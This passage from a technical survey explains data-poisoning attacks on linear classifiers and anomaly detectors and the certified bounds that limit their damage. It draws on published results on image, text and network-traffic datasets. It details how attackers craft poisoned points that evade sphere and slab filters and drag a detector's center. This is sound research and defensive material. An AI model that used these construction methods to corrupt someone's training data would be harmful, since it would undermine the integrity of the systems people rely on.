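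An attacker who wants a particular model can use the same kind of algorithm. In *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020) use online convex optimization to add poisoned points one by one until training produces a model close to the target. The distance to the target shrinks as one over the square root of the number of poisoned points. They also prove a lower bound on the number of points needed to reach a given target, so an attacker with fewer points cannot reach it. U instead limits the damage from all models at once.

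### Running for more than εn steps

The algorithm stops after εn steps because the attacker has εn points, but running it longer can tighten the bound. Each additional step produces another valid value of U, so U* can fall but never rise. On Dogfish, with 1,800 clean images, a poisoning rate of 0.005 allows only 9 steps, which is hardly enough to move θ from 0 to a good model.

The candidate attack must contain εn points. Koh and colleagues run extra steps at the start, discard the points from those steps, and keep the last εn. This still gives a lower bound on M, but Proposition 1 no longer limits its distance from U*. A designer can instead keep all T points and give each a weight of εn/T. The proof then works as before with Regret(T)/T, but the attacker may add fractions of a point, so the lower bound applies to a quantity that may be slightly larger than M.

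### What convexity is needed for

The inequality M ≤ U(θ) holds for any loss function, convex or not, and any fixed feasible set, so it applies even to a neural network. But for a network, M is not guaranteed to bound the defender's training loss, because training can get stuck in a bad local minimum where the loss is above M and possibly above U.

The computation also needs a convex loss to be reliable. The maximum of convex functions is convex, so U is convex in θ, and gradient steps approach its global minimum. The regret bound also relies on convexity, as does the lower bound, which requires the exact minimum of the training loss on the poisoned data. A solver that stopped at a local minimum would return too high a value, which might not be a lower bound.

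The feasible set can have any shape, and may even consist of separate points, because the algorithm only has to find the worst feasible point and never averages two of them. The more important requirement is that the filter is fixed. If the filter is fitted to the poisoned data, the position of one poisoned point can affect whether another survives, and the worst attack on a given θ may then need points at several locations.

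Sato, Aumüller and Matsui (2026) applied the exchange of min and max to a problem without this structure in *Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution Functions*. They study database indexes that predict where a key is stored by fitting a line to the sorted keys. Each inserted key moves all larger keys one place along, so the poisoned points interact even when the line is fixed. The attacker wants to raise the error on all keys, including the poisoned ones, so the problem has no counterpart of step (ii). In 3,000 cases small enough to find the optimal attack, their upper bound was at most 1.092 times the error that attack caused. They name the exchange as one source of the difference between the bound and the optimal attack's error.

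### Finding the worst point

Step 1 of the algorithm is the only one that depends on the filter. For the hinge loss, the worst point with label y is the one with the smallest y⟨θ, x⟩. With the sphere and slab filters together, the algorithm solves the following problem once for each label and keeps the point with the higher loss:

minimize y⟨θ, x⟩ over x
subject to ‖x − μ(y)‖² ≤ r(y)²
and |⟨x − μ(y), μ(y) − μ(−y)⟩| ≤ s(y).

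This is a quadratic program, meaning that the variables appear at most squared, and it is convex, so standard software solves it exactly. With the sphere filter alone, the worst point lies at distance r(y) from the class mean μ(y) in the direction −yθ, and its loss is max(0, 1 − y⟨θ, μ(y)⟩ + r(y)‖θ‖).

The two-dimensional filters in the first section use class means (2, 0) and (−2, 0), r = 3 and s = 8. For θ = (1, 0), the worst +1 point under the sphere filter is (−1, 0), with loss 2. The slab filter removes +1 points with a negative first coordinate, which lowers the worst loss to 1. The model θ = (0.6, 0.8) has the same length but is tilted away from the line between the means. Its worst +1 point under the sphere filter is (0.2, −2.4), which the slab filter also allows, so the loss stays at 2.8. Both models classify the class means correctly with margins above 1, but at ε = 0.1 the poison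 adds 0.1 to U for the first model and 0.28 for the second. Minimizing U therefore favors models that rely on the direction in which the slab filter limits the poison.

The same approach works for other filters and losses, as long as the loss can be maximized over F. With more than two classes, the algorithm tries every label. Steinhardt and colleagues suggest that dynamic programming could maximize the loss over some discrete sets, such as the texts that a language-model filter would accept.

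### Text and whole numbers

A text classifier often represents a document by its word counts, so each entry of x must be a nonnegative integer. This constraint turns the quadratic program into an integer quadratic program, which can be very slow to solve. Steinhardt and colleagues handle the bound and the attack separately.

The bound is computed without the whole-number constraint. This gives the attacker more points to choose from, so the maximum cannot decrease and U remains an upper bound. An approximate solution to the integer problem might miss the worst document and make U too low to be a valid bound.

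The attack needs points that correspond to real word counts. The researchers ran the solver Gurobi on the integer problem and accepted approximate solutions, since any feasible document is a valid attack. The IMDB dataset of film reviews, with 89,527 distinct words, was too large even for this approach, so they rounded the relaxed solution at random instead. For example, an entry of 0.3 becomes 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise.

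Dropping the requirement that word counts be whole numbers can loosen the bound considerably. Suppose a class mean is at zero, the sphere radius is 5, and the model gives 2,500 words a weight of −0.01 each. A document's squared length may not exceed 25, so a real document labelled +1 can contain at most 25 of these words, once each, for a score of −0.25 and a loss of 1.25. A relaxed document can contain 0.1 of each of the 2,500 words, which also gives a squared length of 25, but its score is −2.5 and its loss is 3.5. The attacker cannot make this into a real document by random rounding, because the result would contain about 250 words and have a squared length of about 250, far over the limit.

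Koh and colleagues fix the rounding problem by limiting the expected squared distance after rounding. For an entry x between the whole numbers k and k + 1, they replace x² with (2k + 1)x − k(k + 1). This equals x² when x is a whole number and is larger in between, so it penalizes fractions. The constraint is linear once the program includes enough of these line segments. They use it to build attacks, but it would also tighten the upper bound. Every real document that passes the sphere filter satisfies the new constraint, so the maximum loss under it is still a valid bound. In the example, the constraint lowers the worst loss from 3.5 to 1.25.

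### When the bound overstates the damage

In the one-parameter example, the test points are the same as the clean training points and the filter deletes none of them, so steps (i) and (iii) introduce no error. The duality gap can also be zero, as the run of the algorithm showed. Still, the certificate at ε = 0.1 is 0.3, while no attack of that size causes any clean loss. The first section showed that training always ends at θ ≥ 1 when 2ε < 1, so every clean point has zero loss. The entire 0.3 comes from the poisoned points, which have a loss of 3 each.

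The difference comes from step (ii). For a given attack, the excess is exactly

(1/n) L(θ̃; D_c ∪ D_p) − (1/n) L(θ̃; D_c) = ε × (average loss of θ̃ on the poisoned points).

Above ε = 0.5 the attacker can make the model fit the poison instead of the clean data, and step (ii) is then nearly tight.

Suppose that at ε = 0.6 the attacker again gives all the poisoned points the product −2. Between θ = −0.5 and θ = 1, lowering θ raises the clean loss by 1 per unit and lowers the poisoned loss by 1.2 per unit. Training ends at θ = −0.5, where the poisoned points have zero loss, every clean prediction is wrong, and the clean loss is 1.5, compared with a bound of 1.6. The attacker does more damage with a less extreme product of −1.7. The poisoned loss then falls by only 1.02 per unit, which is still more than the clean loss rises, and it reaches zero at θ = −0.588, where the clean loss is 1.588.

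| ε | Lowest value of U | Highest clean loss an attack can force |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 0.49 | 1.47 | 0 |
| 0.51 | 1.51 | just under 1.51 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | just under 1.6 |

The actual damage is zero until ε reaches 0.5, where it jumps, while the bound rises smoothly through that point. Once ε reaches 1/3, the bound is at least 1 and no longer limits the error rate. A tighter filter lowers the bound and keeps the damage at zero for larger ε. For a sphere of radius r greater than 1, the damage is zero and the bound is rε as long as ε is below 1/(r − 1). With r = 2, the damage is zero for any ε below 1, and the bound at ε = 0.1 is 0.2.

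An attack that achieves M is also not necessarily the most harmful one. At ε = 0.6, an attacker can reach a training loss of 1.6 by giving 17 of every 18 poisoned points the product −2 and the remaining one the product 4. Every θ from −0.5 to 0.25 then has the same training loss, but the clean loss ranges from 1.5 to 0.75. Koh and colleagues identified this as a weakness of the candidate attack at low poisoning rates, because the attack may consist of points that the trained model never fits. To strengthen it, they first find decoy parameters, a model with a high test loss that still fits the clean training data fairly well. They then allow only poisoned points whose loss under the decoy is below a threshold, 0.25 in their experiments. In the example, a decoy at θ = −0.5 would restrict the products to between −2 and −1.5, which excludes the useless points at 4. The restriction makes the attack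 stronger but cannot lower the certificate, because a real attacker need not follow it.

The sudden jump in the example is partly due to its simplicity, as the clean points have no spread and the model has no offset. Suya and colleagues worked out the optimal attack exactly for a less artificial one-dimensional case, in which each class follows a normal distribution and the model chooses a direction, +1 or −1, and an offset. The best attack places wrongly labeled points at one or both ends of the permitted range. If the attack is strong enough, it reverses the model's direction. With class means at −1 and 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, this reversal raises the error from 2.3% to 97.7%. A weaker attack can still move the boundary, and a shift of 0.5 raises the error to about 8%.

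Removing the slack from step (ii) altogether requires maximizing the clean loss itself, which brings back the bilevel problem. Costa and colleagues do this for logistic regression by replacing the defender's training with the condition that the gradient of the training loss is zero. After some rewriting, the only non-convex parts left are products of two unknowns. The solver SCIP encloses each product in a convex region and repeatedly subdivides the variables' ranges, which yields upper bounds on the damage that tighten as it runs. Their formulation gave substantially better bounds than the direct one within the same time limit. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) also pursues exact answers on problems of moderate size, including for linear support vector machines. On the Halfmoons dataset, its method finds an optimal attack with 5 flipped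 labels and still gives a valid upper bound for 6 or more. According to the paper, exact certification is often intractable for larger problems. Computing U, by contrast, requires finding only one worst point at a time.

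## What the bounds gave on real datasets, and why they differ

Steinhardt and colleagues computed the certificate U* and its candidate attack on two image datasets and two text datasets, always with a support vector machine as the learner. The defender combined the oracle sphere and slab filters, with thresholds at the 70th percentile of the clean data, so each filter alone deleted about 30% of the clean points.

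### Two image datasets that resist attack

The MNIST-1-7 classifier works on pixels. For Dogfish, an existing image-recognition network, Inception-v3, first converts each photograph into 2,048 numbers. The network stays fixed, and the support vector machine learns from those numbers alone.

At ε = 0.3, the certificate limits the error to 7% on MNIST-1-7 and 10% on Dogfish if steps (i) and (iii) hold. No attack that Steinhardt and colleagues ran raised the test error above 4% on either dataset. Their candidate attack was consistently stronger than the other two they tried, a gradient method that moves poisoned points to raise the test loss and a simple attack that inserts mislabeled copies of clean points.

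U(θ) includes ε times the worst loss on any feasible point, so the MNIST-1-7 certificate of 0.07 at ε = 0.3 means that the worst loss is at most 0.07/0.3, or 0.23. A point with a hinge loss of at most 0.23 has a score of at least 0.77 on the correct side of the boundary, so the model behind the certificate correctly classifies every point that passes the oracle filter. On Dogfish the worst loss is at most 0.33, so the same is true there. Even with one poisoned point for every clean one, U for the MNIST-1-7 model would be at most 0.23.

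This explains why the bounds are tight on images. The candidate attack forces a training loss equal to U*, and except at small ε the trained model fits the poisoned points almost perfectly, so step (ii) adds little. Steinhardt and colleagues think the model can fit any feasible point without losing much accuracy elsewhere. Most of the poisoned data in their MNIST-1-7 attack lies close to a single point on the edge of the feasible set. They also gave the attacker more freedom than a real one would have, since they did not require pixel values to stay between 0 and 1.

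### Two text datasets that do not

The text classifiers use word features. About 30% of the Enron training e-mails are spam, and the IMDB training set has 25,000 film reviews. Without poisoning, the classifiers get 97% of the Enron test data and 88% of the IMDB test data right.

On IMDB, 3% poisoned data raised the test error from 12% to 23%, even though every poisoned review had to pass the oracle filter. The attack planted 750 reviews and caused about 2,750 additional mistakes on a test set of 25,000.

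On text, the certified upper bounds are much higher than the damage from the attacks. The upper bound allows fractional word counts and the attack uses approximate or rounded solutions. Both widen the gap, so the minimax loss could lie anywhere in a wide interval. The computation locates the minimax loss almost exactly on images, but on text it mainly yields an attack, which is enough to show that the filter fails.

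### Stronger attacks against a looser filter

Koh and colleagues tested their three attacks on the same four datasets, against a defender who fits the filter to the poisoned data and deletes only the most extreme 5% of each class. They ran their five filters one at a time against each attack and reported the error under the filter that worked best for the defender.

At ε = 0.03, the strongest attack raised the test error on Enron from 3% to 23.7% and on IMDB from 12% to 29.2%. The three attacks gave similar results on Enron, where the weakest reached 18.3%. Their running times differed far more. To reach 17% error on Enron, one attack took 27 seconds, another 28 minutes and the third nearly five hours.

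The rise on IMDB from 23% in 2017 to 29% does not come entirely from a better attack, because the later defender used looser thresholds. Results on Enron give more direct evidence that the 2017 candidate attack was not the worst possible on text. Koh and colleagues ran it there with their improved rounding, and a filter that deletes high-loss points held the error to 10.0%, compared with 23.7% for their own version of the attack. The 2017 attack does not try to evade that kind of filter. Koh and colleagues also report that it does worse without the improved rounding.

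The image results held up better. On MNIST-1-7, 3% poisoned data had no appreciable effect. On Dogfish, it raised the error from 1% to 8%, which is a real weakness. That error is below the certified 10%, but the certificate is for a filter that deletes 30% of the data, so it is little evidence about the attacked filter, which deletes 5%.

| Dataset | Training points | Features | Clean test error | Oracle filter (Steinhardt and colleagues) | Filter deleting 5% of each class, ε = 0.03 (Koh and colleagues) |
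|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 | 13,007 | 784 | 0.7% | Certified at most 7%, attacks reached at most 4%, ε = 0.3 | Almost unchanged |
| Dogfish | 1,800 | 2,048 | 1.3% | Certified at most 10%, attacks reached at most 4%, ε = 0.3 | 8% |
| Enron | 4,137 | over 5,000 | 2.9% | Wide gap between bound and attack | 23.7% |
| IMDB | 25,000 | 89,527 | 11.9% | Attack reached 23%, ε = 0.03 | 29.2% |

The resistance to poisoning seen on MNIST-1-7 does not extend to handwritten digits in general. When Koh and colleagues attacked a classifier for all ten digits, 3% poisoned data raised its error from 7.5% to 13.7%.

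The poisoning rate ε is a natural yardstick for these increases. Suppose a learner could directly minimize the number of mistakes on its training data. If the best model makes e mistakes per clean point on the clean data, it makes at most e + ε per clean point on the mixture, even if it gets every poisoned point wrong. The learner's chosen model does at least as well on the mixture, so its clean training error is at most e + ε. Koh and colleagues make essentially this argument. Any increase above ε comes from using the hinge loss instead. On Enron, the attack increased the error by about seven times ε.

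### How extra features help the attacker

Steinhardt and colleagues attribute IMDB's vulnerability to poisoning to its many irrelevant features, which enlarge the feasible set without moving the classes further apart. Koh and colleagues also suspect high dimension and poor class separation, but consider the cause an open question.

The sphere filter shows how extra features can help an attacker. Suppose the two class means are at +1 and −1 in the first feature and agree in all others, and every feature has a standard deviation of 0.3 within each class. With 100 features, a typical clean point is about 0.3 × √100 = 3 away from its class mean. With 10,000 features, it is about 30 away. The defender has to set the filter's radius near that distance or lose most of the clean data. A clean point's distance is spread over all its features, but an attacker can put all of it in one direction. The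 attacker can therefore move a point from its class mean by about 1.5 times the gap between the classes with 100 features, and by about 15 times the gap with 10,000.

The slab filter removes points that lie too far from their class mean along the line between the two class means, and its effectiveness depends on how far apart the means are. If the points of each class are normally distributed along that line, a threshold at the 70th percentile keeps those within 1.04 standard deviations of their mean. Every point it keeps is then on its own class's side of the midpoint, provided the means are at least 2.1 standard deviations apart. If the defender deletes only 5% of points, the limit rises to 1.96 standard deviations and the means must be 3.9 apart. When the classes overlap more than this, wrongly labelled points can pass the filter even though they lie on the other class's side.

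An experiment by Koh and colleagues fits this explanation. Without the slab filter, their gradient-based attack reached 4% error on MNIST-1-7 and 8% on Dogfish with only 1% poisoned data. The slab filter lowered the Dogfish error to 5%. On Enron, the filter also lowered the error by only a few points, but the error there was already above 20%.

The slab filter does not constrain the remaining directions. Attacks along them would not affect a model that relied only on the difference between the class means, but a trained model rarely does. IMDB has more than three times as many words as reviews, so some words that carry no information about a film will appear to predict the label by chance. The model gives these words weight, which an attacker can exploit.

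### Separation, spread and width

Suya and colleagues attacked linear models trained without a filter. Their four methods mostly did about equally well on any one dataset, but the results varied greatly between datasets. The error rose by more than 30 points on Enron, a spam dataset, and the error of the support vector machine rose by about 9 points on Dogfish. The attacks were ineffective on Adult, a dataset of census records.

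The clean error predicts these differences poorly. Suya and colleagues made Enron easier to classify by removing the 3% of points nearest the clean model's boundary, but the attacks still raised the error by more than 30 points.

Similar results from four attacks might mean that a dataset is robust, or that all four attacks share a weakness. To tell these apart, Suya and colleagues defined an optimal attack as one that causes the highest possible test error within the budget. They defined it both for a finite training set and for an idealized learner that trains on the whole distribution p* plus a poisoned distribution with weight at most ε. The second version is easier to analyze because it has no sampling error.

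Their Theorem 4.3 connects the two. It needs three conditions:

- Training and expected loss differ by at most κ for all models at once, with high probability.
- The loss curves upward at a rate of at least b in every direction, which gives a single best model. A penalty on the length of θ can supply this.
- The error rate changes by at most G when θ moves by one unit.

Under these conditions, the error rates that the two optimal attacks cause differ by at most 2G√(κ/b). For linear models κ typically shrinks as 1/√n, so this limit shrinks as n^(-1/4), and halving it takes 16 times as much data. The theorem justifies studying the idealized problem, but the limit may be too loose to be useful for a dataset of a few thousand points.

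For general distributions, Suya and colleagues bound the damage using the clean model θ_c. They replace each point by its score ⟨θ_c, x⟩ and look at three quantities on that line. The projected separability is the distance between the average scores of the two classes. The projected standard deviation measures the spread of scores within the classes. The projected constraint size is the difference between the highest and lowest score that any permitted point can have, written Size below. For the hinge loss, their main theorem for general distributions says that for every attack with budget ε,

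error of the poisoned model ≤ T(θ_c) + ε(1 + Size),

where T(θ_c) is the clean model's expected loss. The reasoning is the same as for U, with θ_c as the model. If the boundary of θ_c passes through the feasible set, no permitted point can be on the wrong side by more than Size, so no poisoned point costs θ_c more than 1 + Size.

Separability and spread affect both terms of the bound, though neither appears in the formula. If the classes overlap, T(θ_c) is high. If the classes are close together, θ_c needs large weights to give most points a score of at least 1 on the correct side, and large weights also stretch the feasible set. The argument works for any model, so the table uses one whose weight vector is just long enough to give zero loss to every point within three standard deviations of its class mean. It shows the second term of the bound at ε = 0.03, with all distances measured along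 the model's direction.

| Distance between class means | Standard deviation | Width of the feasible set | ε(1 + Size) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 20 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 20 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 14 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 20 | 1.23 |

In the first row, points three standard deviations from their mean are 2 away from the boundary, so the model must have length 0.5 and Size is 10. In the last row they are 0.5 away, so the model must have length 2 and Size is 40. A filter helps by reducing the width, as in the third row, but it helps little when the classes are close together.

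The formula also shows how dimension affects the bound when there is no filter. If every feature lies between 0 and 1, the score is highest when all features with positive weights are 1 and the rest are 0, and lowest when these values are reversed. Size is then the sum of the absolute values of the weights. With 5,000 words as features and an average absolute weight of 0.02, Size is 100 and the second term at ε = 0.03 is about 3.

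According to Suya and colleagues, these three quantities largely explain which of their benchmark datasets were vulnerable. This supports the theory, but a wide feasible set only suggests that a dataset is vulnerable, because an upper bound cannot show that an attack exists. In the one-parameter example, the formula gave 0.9 even though no attack could do any damage. Suya and colleagues also conclude that a defender can improve robustness by choosing features that separate the classes better, as well as by filtering.

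### Filters that provably hold or fail in online learning

All these results concern a learner that trains on the whole dataset at once. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019), in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, study a learner that receives examples one at a time and adjusts θ a little after each, as a malware detector might. The learner uses the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−y⟨θ, x⟩)), with step size η. The defender builds the filter from clean data before the stream begins and does not change it afterwards.

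The attacker knows the whole clean stream, can insert up to K points anywhere in it, and aims to bring the final model within distance δ of a chosen target θ*. Wang and colleagues distinguish three regimes. In the easy regime, a simple attack reaches the target quickly. In the hard regime, no attack reaches it, however many points it inserts. In between, attacks may exist but are less simple or less powerful.

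A filter that only limits the length of x to at most R is always in the easy regime. The attacker needs a number of points proportional to log(‖θ*‖/δ), so each halving of the remaining distance takes a constant number of additional points. The total does not grow with the length of the clean stream, because the attacker can put the poisoned points at the end, after the clean data has had its effect. A smaller R slows the attack, roughly in proportion to 1/(ηR), but also rejects clean points and slows the learning.

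The hard regime follows from the form of the update, which adds a positive multiple of yx to θ at each step. A point x with label −1 has the same effect as −x with label +1, so one can rewrite the feasible set to make every label +1. Suppose the rewritten set lies inside a convex set G. Every update, clean or poisoned, then adds a positive multiple of a point in G, and the sum of the updates is also a positive multiple of a point in G. If G contains no point in the direction from the starting model θ₀ to θ*, the learner can never reach θ*.

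Suppose the class means are again (2, 0) and (−2, 0), with a sphere filter around each. After rewriting, the two spheres coincide, centered at (2, 0). With a radius of 1.5, every point in the sphere has a first coordinate of at least 0.5, so every update increases the first weight, and no attacker can make the model rely less on the first feature. With a radius of 3, the sphere contains the origin and short vectors in every direction, so the simple attack succeeds quickly. Wang and colleagues prove that, in general, the sphere filter is in the easy regime whenever its radius exceeds the distance from the origin to the nearer class mean. This result depends on where the origin lies, so shifting all the features by a constant can change the regime.

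They also study a weaker attacker, who can insert points only at fixed positions, knows only the part of the stream that has already arrived, and wants to raise the loss on the clean examples throughout. In two worked examples, filters do well on low-dimensional data with well-separated classes, while the attacker succeeds more easily in higher dimensions with smaller margins. Their experiments show the same pattern, as do the image and text results above. They conclude that the slab filter may be highly effective overall, but they assume it is built on clean data, which many defenders cannot get.

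### Attacks on a single prediction

A limit on average error does not guarantee that any particular input is classified correctly. MNIST-1-7 has 2,163 test images, so a certified error of 7% allows about 150 mistakes, and a targeted attacker may need only one. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) studies targeted attacks in which the attacker can change training labels but not add points or alter features. The attacker knows that the victim uses a linear classifier, but not which loss or training procedure.

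Gupta and colleagues define the robustness r of a test point as the smallest number of label changes after which some linear classifier fits every training label and gives the test point the label the attacker wants. Computing r exactly is NP-complete, so no efficient algorithm is likely to exist. They compute lower and upper bounds on r instead.

The lower bound comes from splitting the training data into parts, solving the problem exactly on each part, and adding up the results. Any set of label changes that works for the whole dataset also works for each part, so the sum cannot exceed r. The upper bound comes from adding many copies of the test point with the attacker's label and training a classifier on the enlarged set. If the classifier gives the test point that label, the number of original training points it misclassifies is an upper bound on r.

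Across 15 datasets, the average upper bound ranged from 1% of the training labels, for telling handwritten 0s from 4s, to 31% on a loan dataset. For one handwritten 0, changing two training labels was enough to make a linear classifier label it a 4. The lower bounds were much weaker. On a census dataset with 80,136 training points, the average upper bound was 2,542 label changes and the average lower bound was 87, and for most test points the lower bound was 0. One reason is that a linear classifier can usually fit any labels on a part of the training set with fewer points than features, so such a part adds nothing to the lower bound. Larger parts would give better bounds but take much longer to solve.

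The definition of r also limits what the bounds mean for a defender. If no linear classifier fits the clean training data perfectly, r includes the labels that would have to change to make a perfect fit possible, so it can be far larger than the number of label changes an attacker needs against a learner that tolerates some training errors. In the other direction, a victim trained on labels changed according to the upper bound does not always give the attacker's answer. On the digits this happened for only 17% of test points, while on several text datasets it happened for nearly all of them.

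Another approach to single predictions is the Lethal Dose Conjecture. It states that a dataset of N points can tolerate on the order of N/m poisoned points, where m is the number of clean examples the most data-efficient learner needs to predict the test point correctly. If m is 100, a dataset of 10,000 points would tolerate on the order of 100 poisoned points. The conjecture covers all learning algorithms and attackers who insert, delete or modify points. Suya and colleagues consider it too pessimistic for indiscriminate attacks that only add points, and note that m is usually unknown.

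## When the attacker can move the filter

The certificates for trained classifiers so far assume that the poisoned data cannot change the filter. When the defender fits the filter to the poisoned data, an attacker can use some of the poisoned points to shift the filter so that it keeps points a fixed filter would have removed.

### Dragging the center of a detector

Researchers first bounded this kind of damage for anomaly detectors, which flag unusual e-mails or network requests. In *Attacking a Hypersphere Learner*, Joseph, Nelson and colleagues (2019) credit the first analysis to Nelson (2005) and to Nelson and Joseph (2006). Their detector accepts a point if it lies within a fixed distance r of the mean of its training data, so it works like a sphere filter with a single class. It then retrains on the points it accepts. To get a malicious request outside the sphere accepted, the attacker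 sends a series of acceptable points that drag the center toward the request.

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, gave a new proof of the 2006 bound and extended it to more realistic detectors. Kloft and Laskov (2012) published a revised version under the same title. In their model the detector starts from n clean points. The attacker knows the algorithm and its current state, and can add points but not change existing ones. The detector discards any point more than r from its current center, and discarded points have no effect on the center. A single attack point therefore does most harm on the edge of the sphere, in the direction of the malicious request. The i-th such point moves the center by r/(n + i), because the detector now averages over n + i points. After i attack points the center has moved by at most

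D ≤ ln(1 + i/n)

radii. Conversely, moving it by D radii takes at least n(e^D − 1) points. For a detector that starts with 1,000 points, that is about 1,700 points for one radius, 19,000 for three and 147,000 for five.

This protection depends on the detector keeping every past point, which also makes it slow to follow legitimate changes in the traffic. Kloft and Laskov therefore studied detectors that keep only n points and replace an old point with each new one. If the new point replaces a copy of the current mean, every attack point moves the center by r/n, however long the attack has lasted. After i attack points the center has moved i/n radii, so with n = 1,000, moving it five radii takes 5,000 points instead of 147,000.

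An attacker can still move the center of a detector that drops the nearest neighbor of each new point, even though this rule keeps the stored points diverse. In simulations with 100 stored points, Kloft and Laskov found that the center moved at a steady rate, and that in high dimensions it moved faster than under the simpler rule. They also attacked this kind of detector with real web traffic, training it on 250 HTTP requests and trying to get 20 different exploits accepted. The attacker never had to send more than 35% as many points as were in the training set.

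### Limiting the attacker's share

All these figures assume that the attacker sends every new point. Suppose instead that each arriving point comes from the attacker with probability α, the poisoned share, and is otherwise a clean point from a distribution centered on the detector's starting position. If the center has moved by D radii, a clean point pulls it back by D/n radii on average, while a poisoned point pushes it forward by 1/n. The two effects balance when α = (1 − α)D, so the expected displacement never exceeds

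α/(1 − α) = ε

radii, no matter how long the attack lasts. An attacker who controls 5% of the traffic can shift the center by 0.053 radii on average, and one who controls 20% can shift it by 0.25. A malicious request more than 1 + ε radii from the original center therefore stays outside the expected position of the sphere. (The 2012 paper draws this conclusion with its inequality reversed.) The actual position fluctuates around the expected one, but Kloft and Laskov prove that the variance vanishes as the memory and the number of steps grow. In a simulation with α = 0.05 and 100,000 stored points, the center followed the predicted curve closely.

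The bound also assumes that the detector learns from every clean point, but a real detector would reject those that the shifted sphere no longer covers. These points are on the far side and pull the center back hardest, so losing them speeds up the attack. Kloft and Laskov's remedy is to monitor the false alarm rate, the share of clean points that the detector rejects, and to restore a safe state whenever it exceeds a limit φ. This requires someone who can tell which rejected points are clean. With this limit, and if the clean data is symmetric along the attack direction, the expected displacement is at most (ε + φ)/(1 − φ) radii. With α = 0.05 and φ = 0.01, this is 0.063 radii instead of 0.053.

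The same limit applies to a sphere filter on an ordinary training set, as long as every poisoned point survives. Let ε_y be the number of poisoned points with label y per clean point with that label, μ the clean mean of the class, μ̂ the mean that the defender computes, and x̄ the mean of the poisoned points. Then

μ̂ − μ = ε_y(x̄ − μ̂).

The surviving poisoned points all lie within r of μ̂, and so does their mean. The class mean therefore moves by at most ε_y r, and no surviving poisoned point lies more than (1 + ε_y)r from the clean mean. If the two classes are equally large and the attacker puts all the poisoned points in one class, ε_y is 2ε. Poisoned points can then lie up to 1.1r from the clean mean at ε = 0.05, and up to 1.6r at ε = 0.3.

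### A bound for moving class means

The slab filter is harder to analyze because it depends on both class means and changes direction when either moves. Steinhardt and colleagues extended their certificate to a defender who uses both filters, with fixed thresholds r and s and with means computed from the poisoned data. The feasible set then depends on the attack, so the bound function has to account for the whole poisoned set instead of one worst point.

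To make this manageable, they replace the poisoned set with a probability distribution π. A set of εn points corresponds to a distribution that puts weight 1/(εn) on each of them, but the relaxed problem allows any distribution. The new bound function is

Ũ(θ) = (1/n) L(θ; D_c) + ε · max over π of the average loss of θ under π,

where the maximum covers every π whose points all pass the filter that π itself produces. The relaxation only gives the attacker more options, so M ≤ Ũ(θ) still holds for every permitted θ. Here M is the minimax loss over poisoned sets that pass their own filter. Ũ is also still convex in θ, so the algorithm for fixed filters can minimize it in the same way.

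However, the attack and the bound are no longer guaranteed to meet. Proposition 1 collects the worst point from every step into one attack, which passes a fixed filter because each point does. When the filter can move, two attacks that each pass can fail when combined. Suppose a class has its clean mean at 0, the filter's radius is 1, and there is one poisoned point for every two clean ones. If all the poisoned points are at 1.5, the mean moves to 0.5 and they pass, and the same is true at −1.5. If half are at 1.5 and half at −1.5, the mean stays at 0 and the filter removes them all.

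The set of feasible distributions is therefore not convex, and the minimum of Ũ may be well above the damage any attacker can do. Steinhardt and colleagues still look for strong attacks by sampling εn points from the distribution found at each step and keeping the most damaging sample.

### Four points and a 7×7 matrix

Evaluating Ũ at a single θ means searching over all distributions π, but for a support vector machine it is enough to consider those with at most four locations. All the poisoned points labelled +1 that have a positive hinge loss can be replaced with their weighted average. This leaves the class mean unchanged, and therefore the filter too. The averaged point passes the filter because the sphere and the slab are both convex when the means are held fixed. The average loss also stays the same, because the hinge loss is linear in x wherever it is positive. The points with zero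 loss, which add nothing to the loss directly but help to move the mean, can be merged in the same way. The worst distribution therefore needs at most two locations in each of the two classes.

On MNIST-1-7, four locations still amount to 3,136 unknown pixel values. Steinhardt and colleagues reduce this further by fixing the weights of the four points. The defender's mean for class y is then

μ̂(y) = [p_y μ(y) + ε(π_a x_a + π_b x_b)] / [p_y + ε(π_a + π_b)],

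where p_y is the fraction of clean points with label y, x_a and x_b are the poisoned points of that class with and without loss, and π_a and π_b are their weights. (The paper's appendix prints this formula without ε, apparently by mistake.) With the weights fixed, μ̂(y) is a known combination of three vectors. The filter constraints and the loss then depend only on the inner products among seven vectors, namely the four poisoned points, the two clean class means and θ.

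The algorithm can therefore search for the 7×7 matrix of these inner products instead of the points. The clean means and θ already determine six of its 28 distinct entries. The constraints are linear in the entries, except for the requirement that the matrix be positive semidefinite, which guarantees that some set of real vectors has those inner products. This is a semidefinite program, a type of convex problem that standard solvers can solve to global optimality. Its size does not depend on the number of features, and a formula converts the solution back into attack points.

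The four weights add up to 1, so only three can be chosen freely. Steinhardt and colleagues draw them at random many times, solve the semidefinite program for each draw and keep the highest loss. If every draw misses the true maximum, the computed value of Ũ(θ) is too low. The result is therefore only an estimate of an upper bound, unlike the certificate for a fixed filter. Sampling three numbers densely should bring the estimate close to the true maximum, but a strict certificate would need a limit on how much the loss can change between draws.

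The reduction also works only for constraints that inner products can express. Limits on single features, such as pixel values between 0 and 1 or whole-number word counts, cannot be expressed this way. Leaving them out keeps the bound valid but makes it looser.

### The damage on two image datasets

Steinhardt and colleagues ran their attack against a defender who computed the means from the poisoned data. At ε = 0.3, it raised the error on MNIST-1-7 from 1% to 40% and the test hinge loss from 0.03 to 0.69. Under the oracle filter, the error on MNIST-1-7 was at most 4%. On Dogfish, the attack raised the error from 1% to 22% and the hinge loss from 0.05 to 0.59. These figures come from actual attacks, so they do not depend on the approximations in Ũ.

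The results are much better for small amounts of poison. Up to ε = 0.05, the worst-case training loss on MNIST-1-7 is at most 0.12, which limits the error to about 12%. Steinhardt and colleagues report qualitatively similar results on Dogfish. The 12% limit is less certain than the attack results, because it relies on the sampled weights as well as on steps (i) and (iii).

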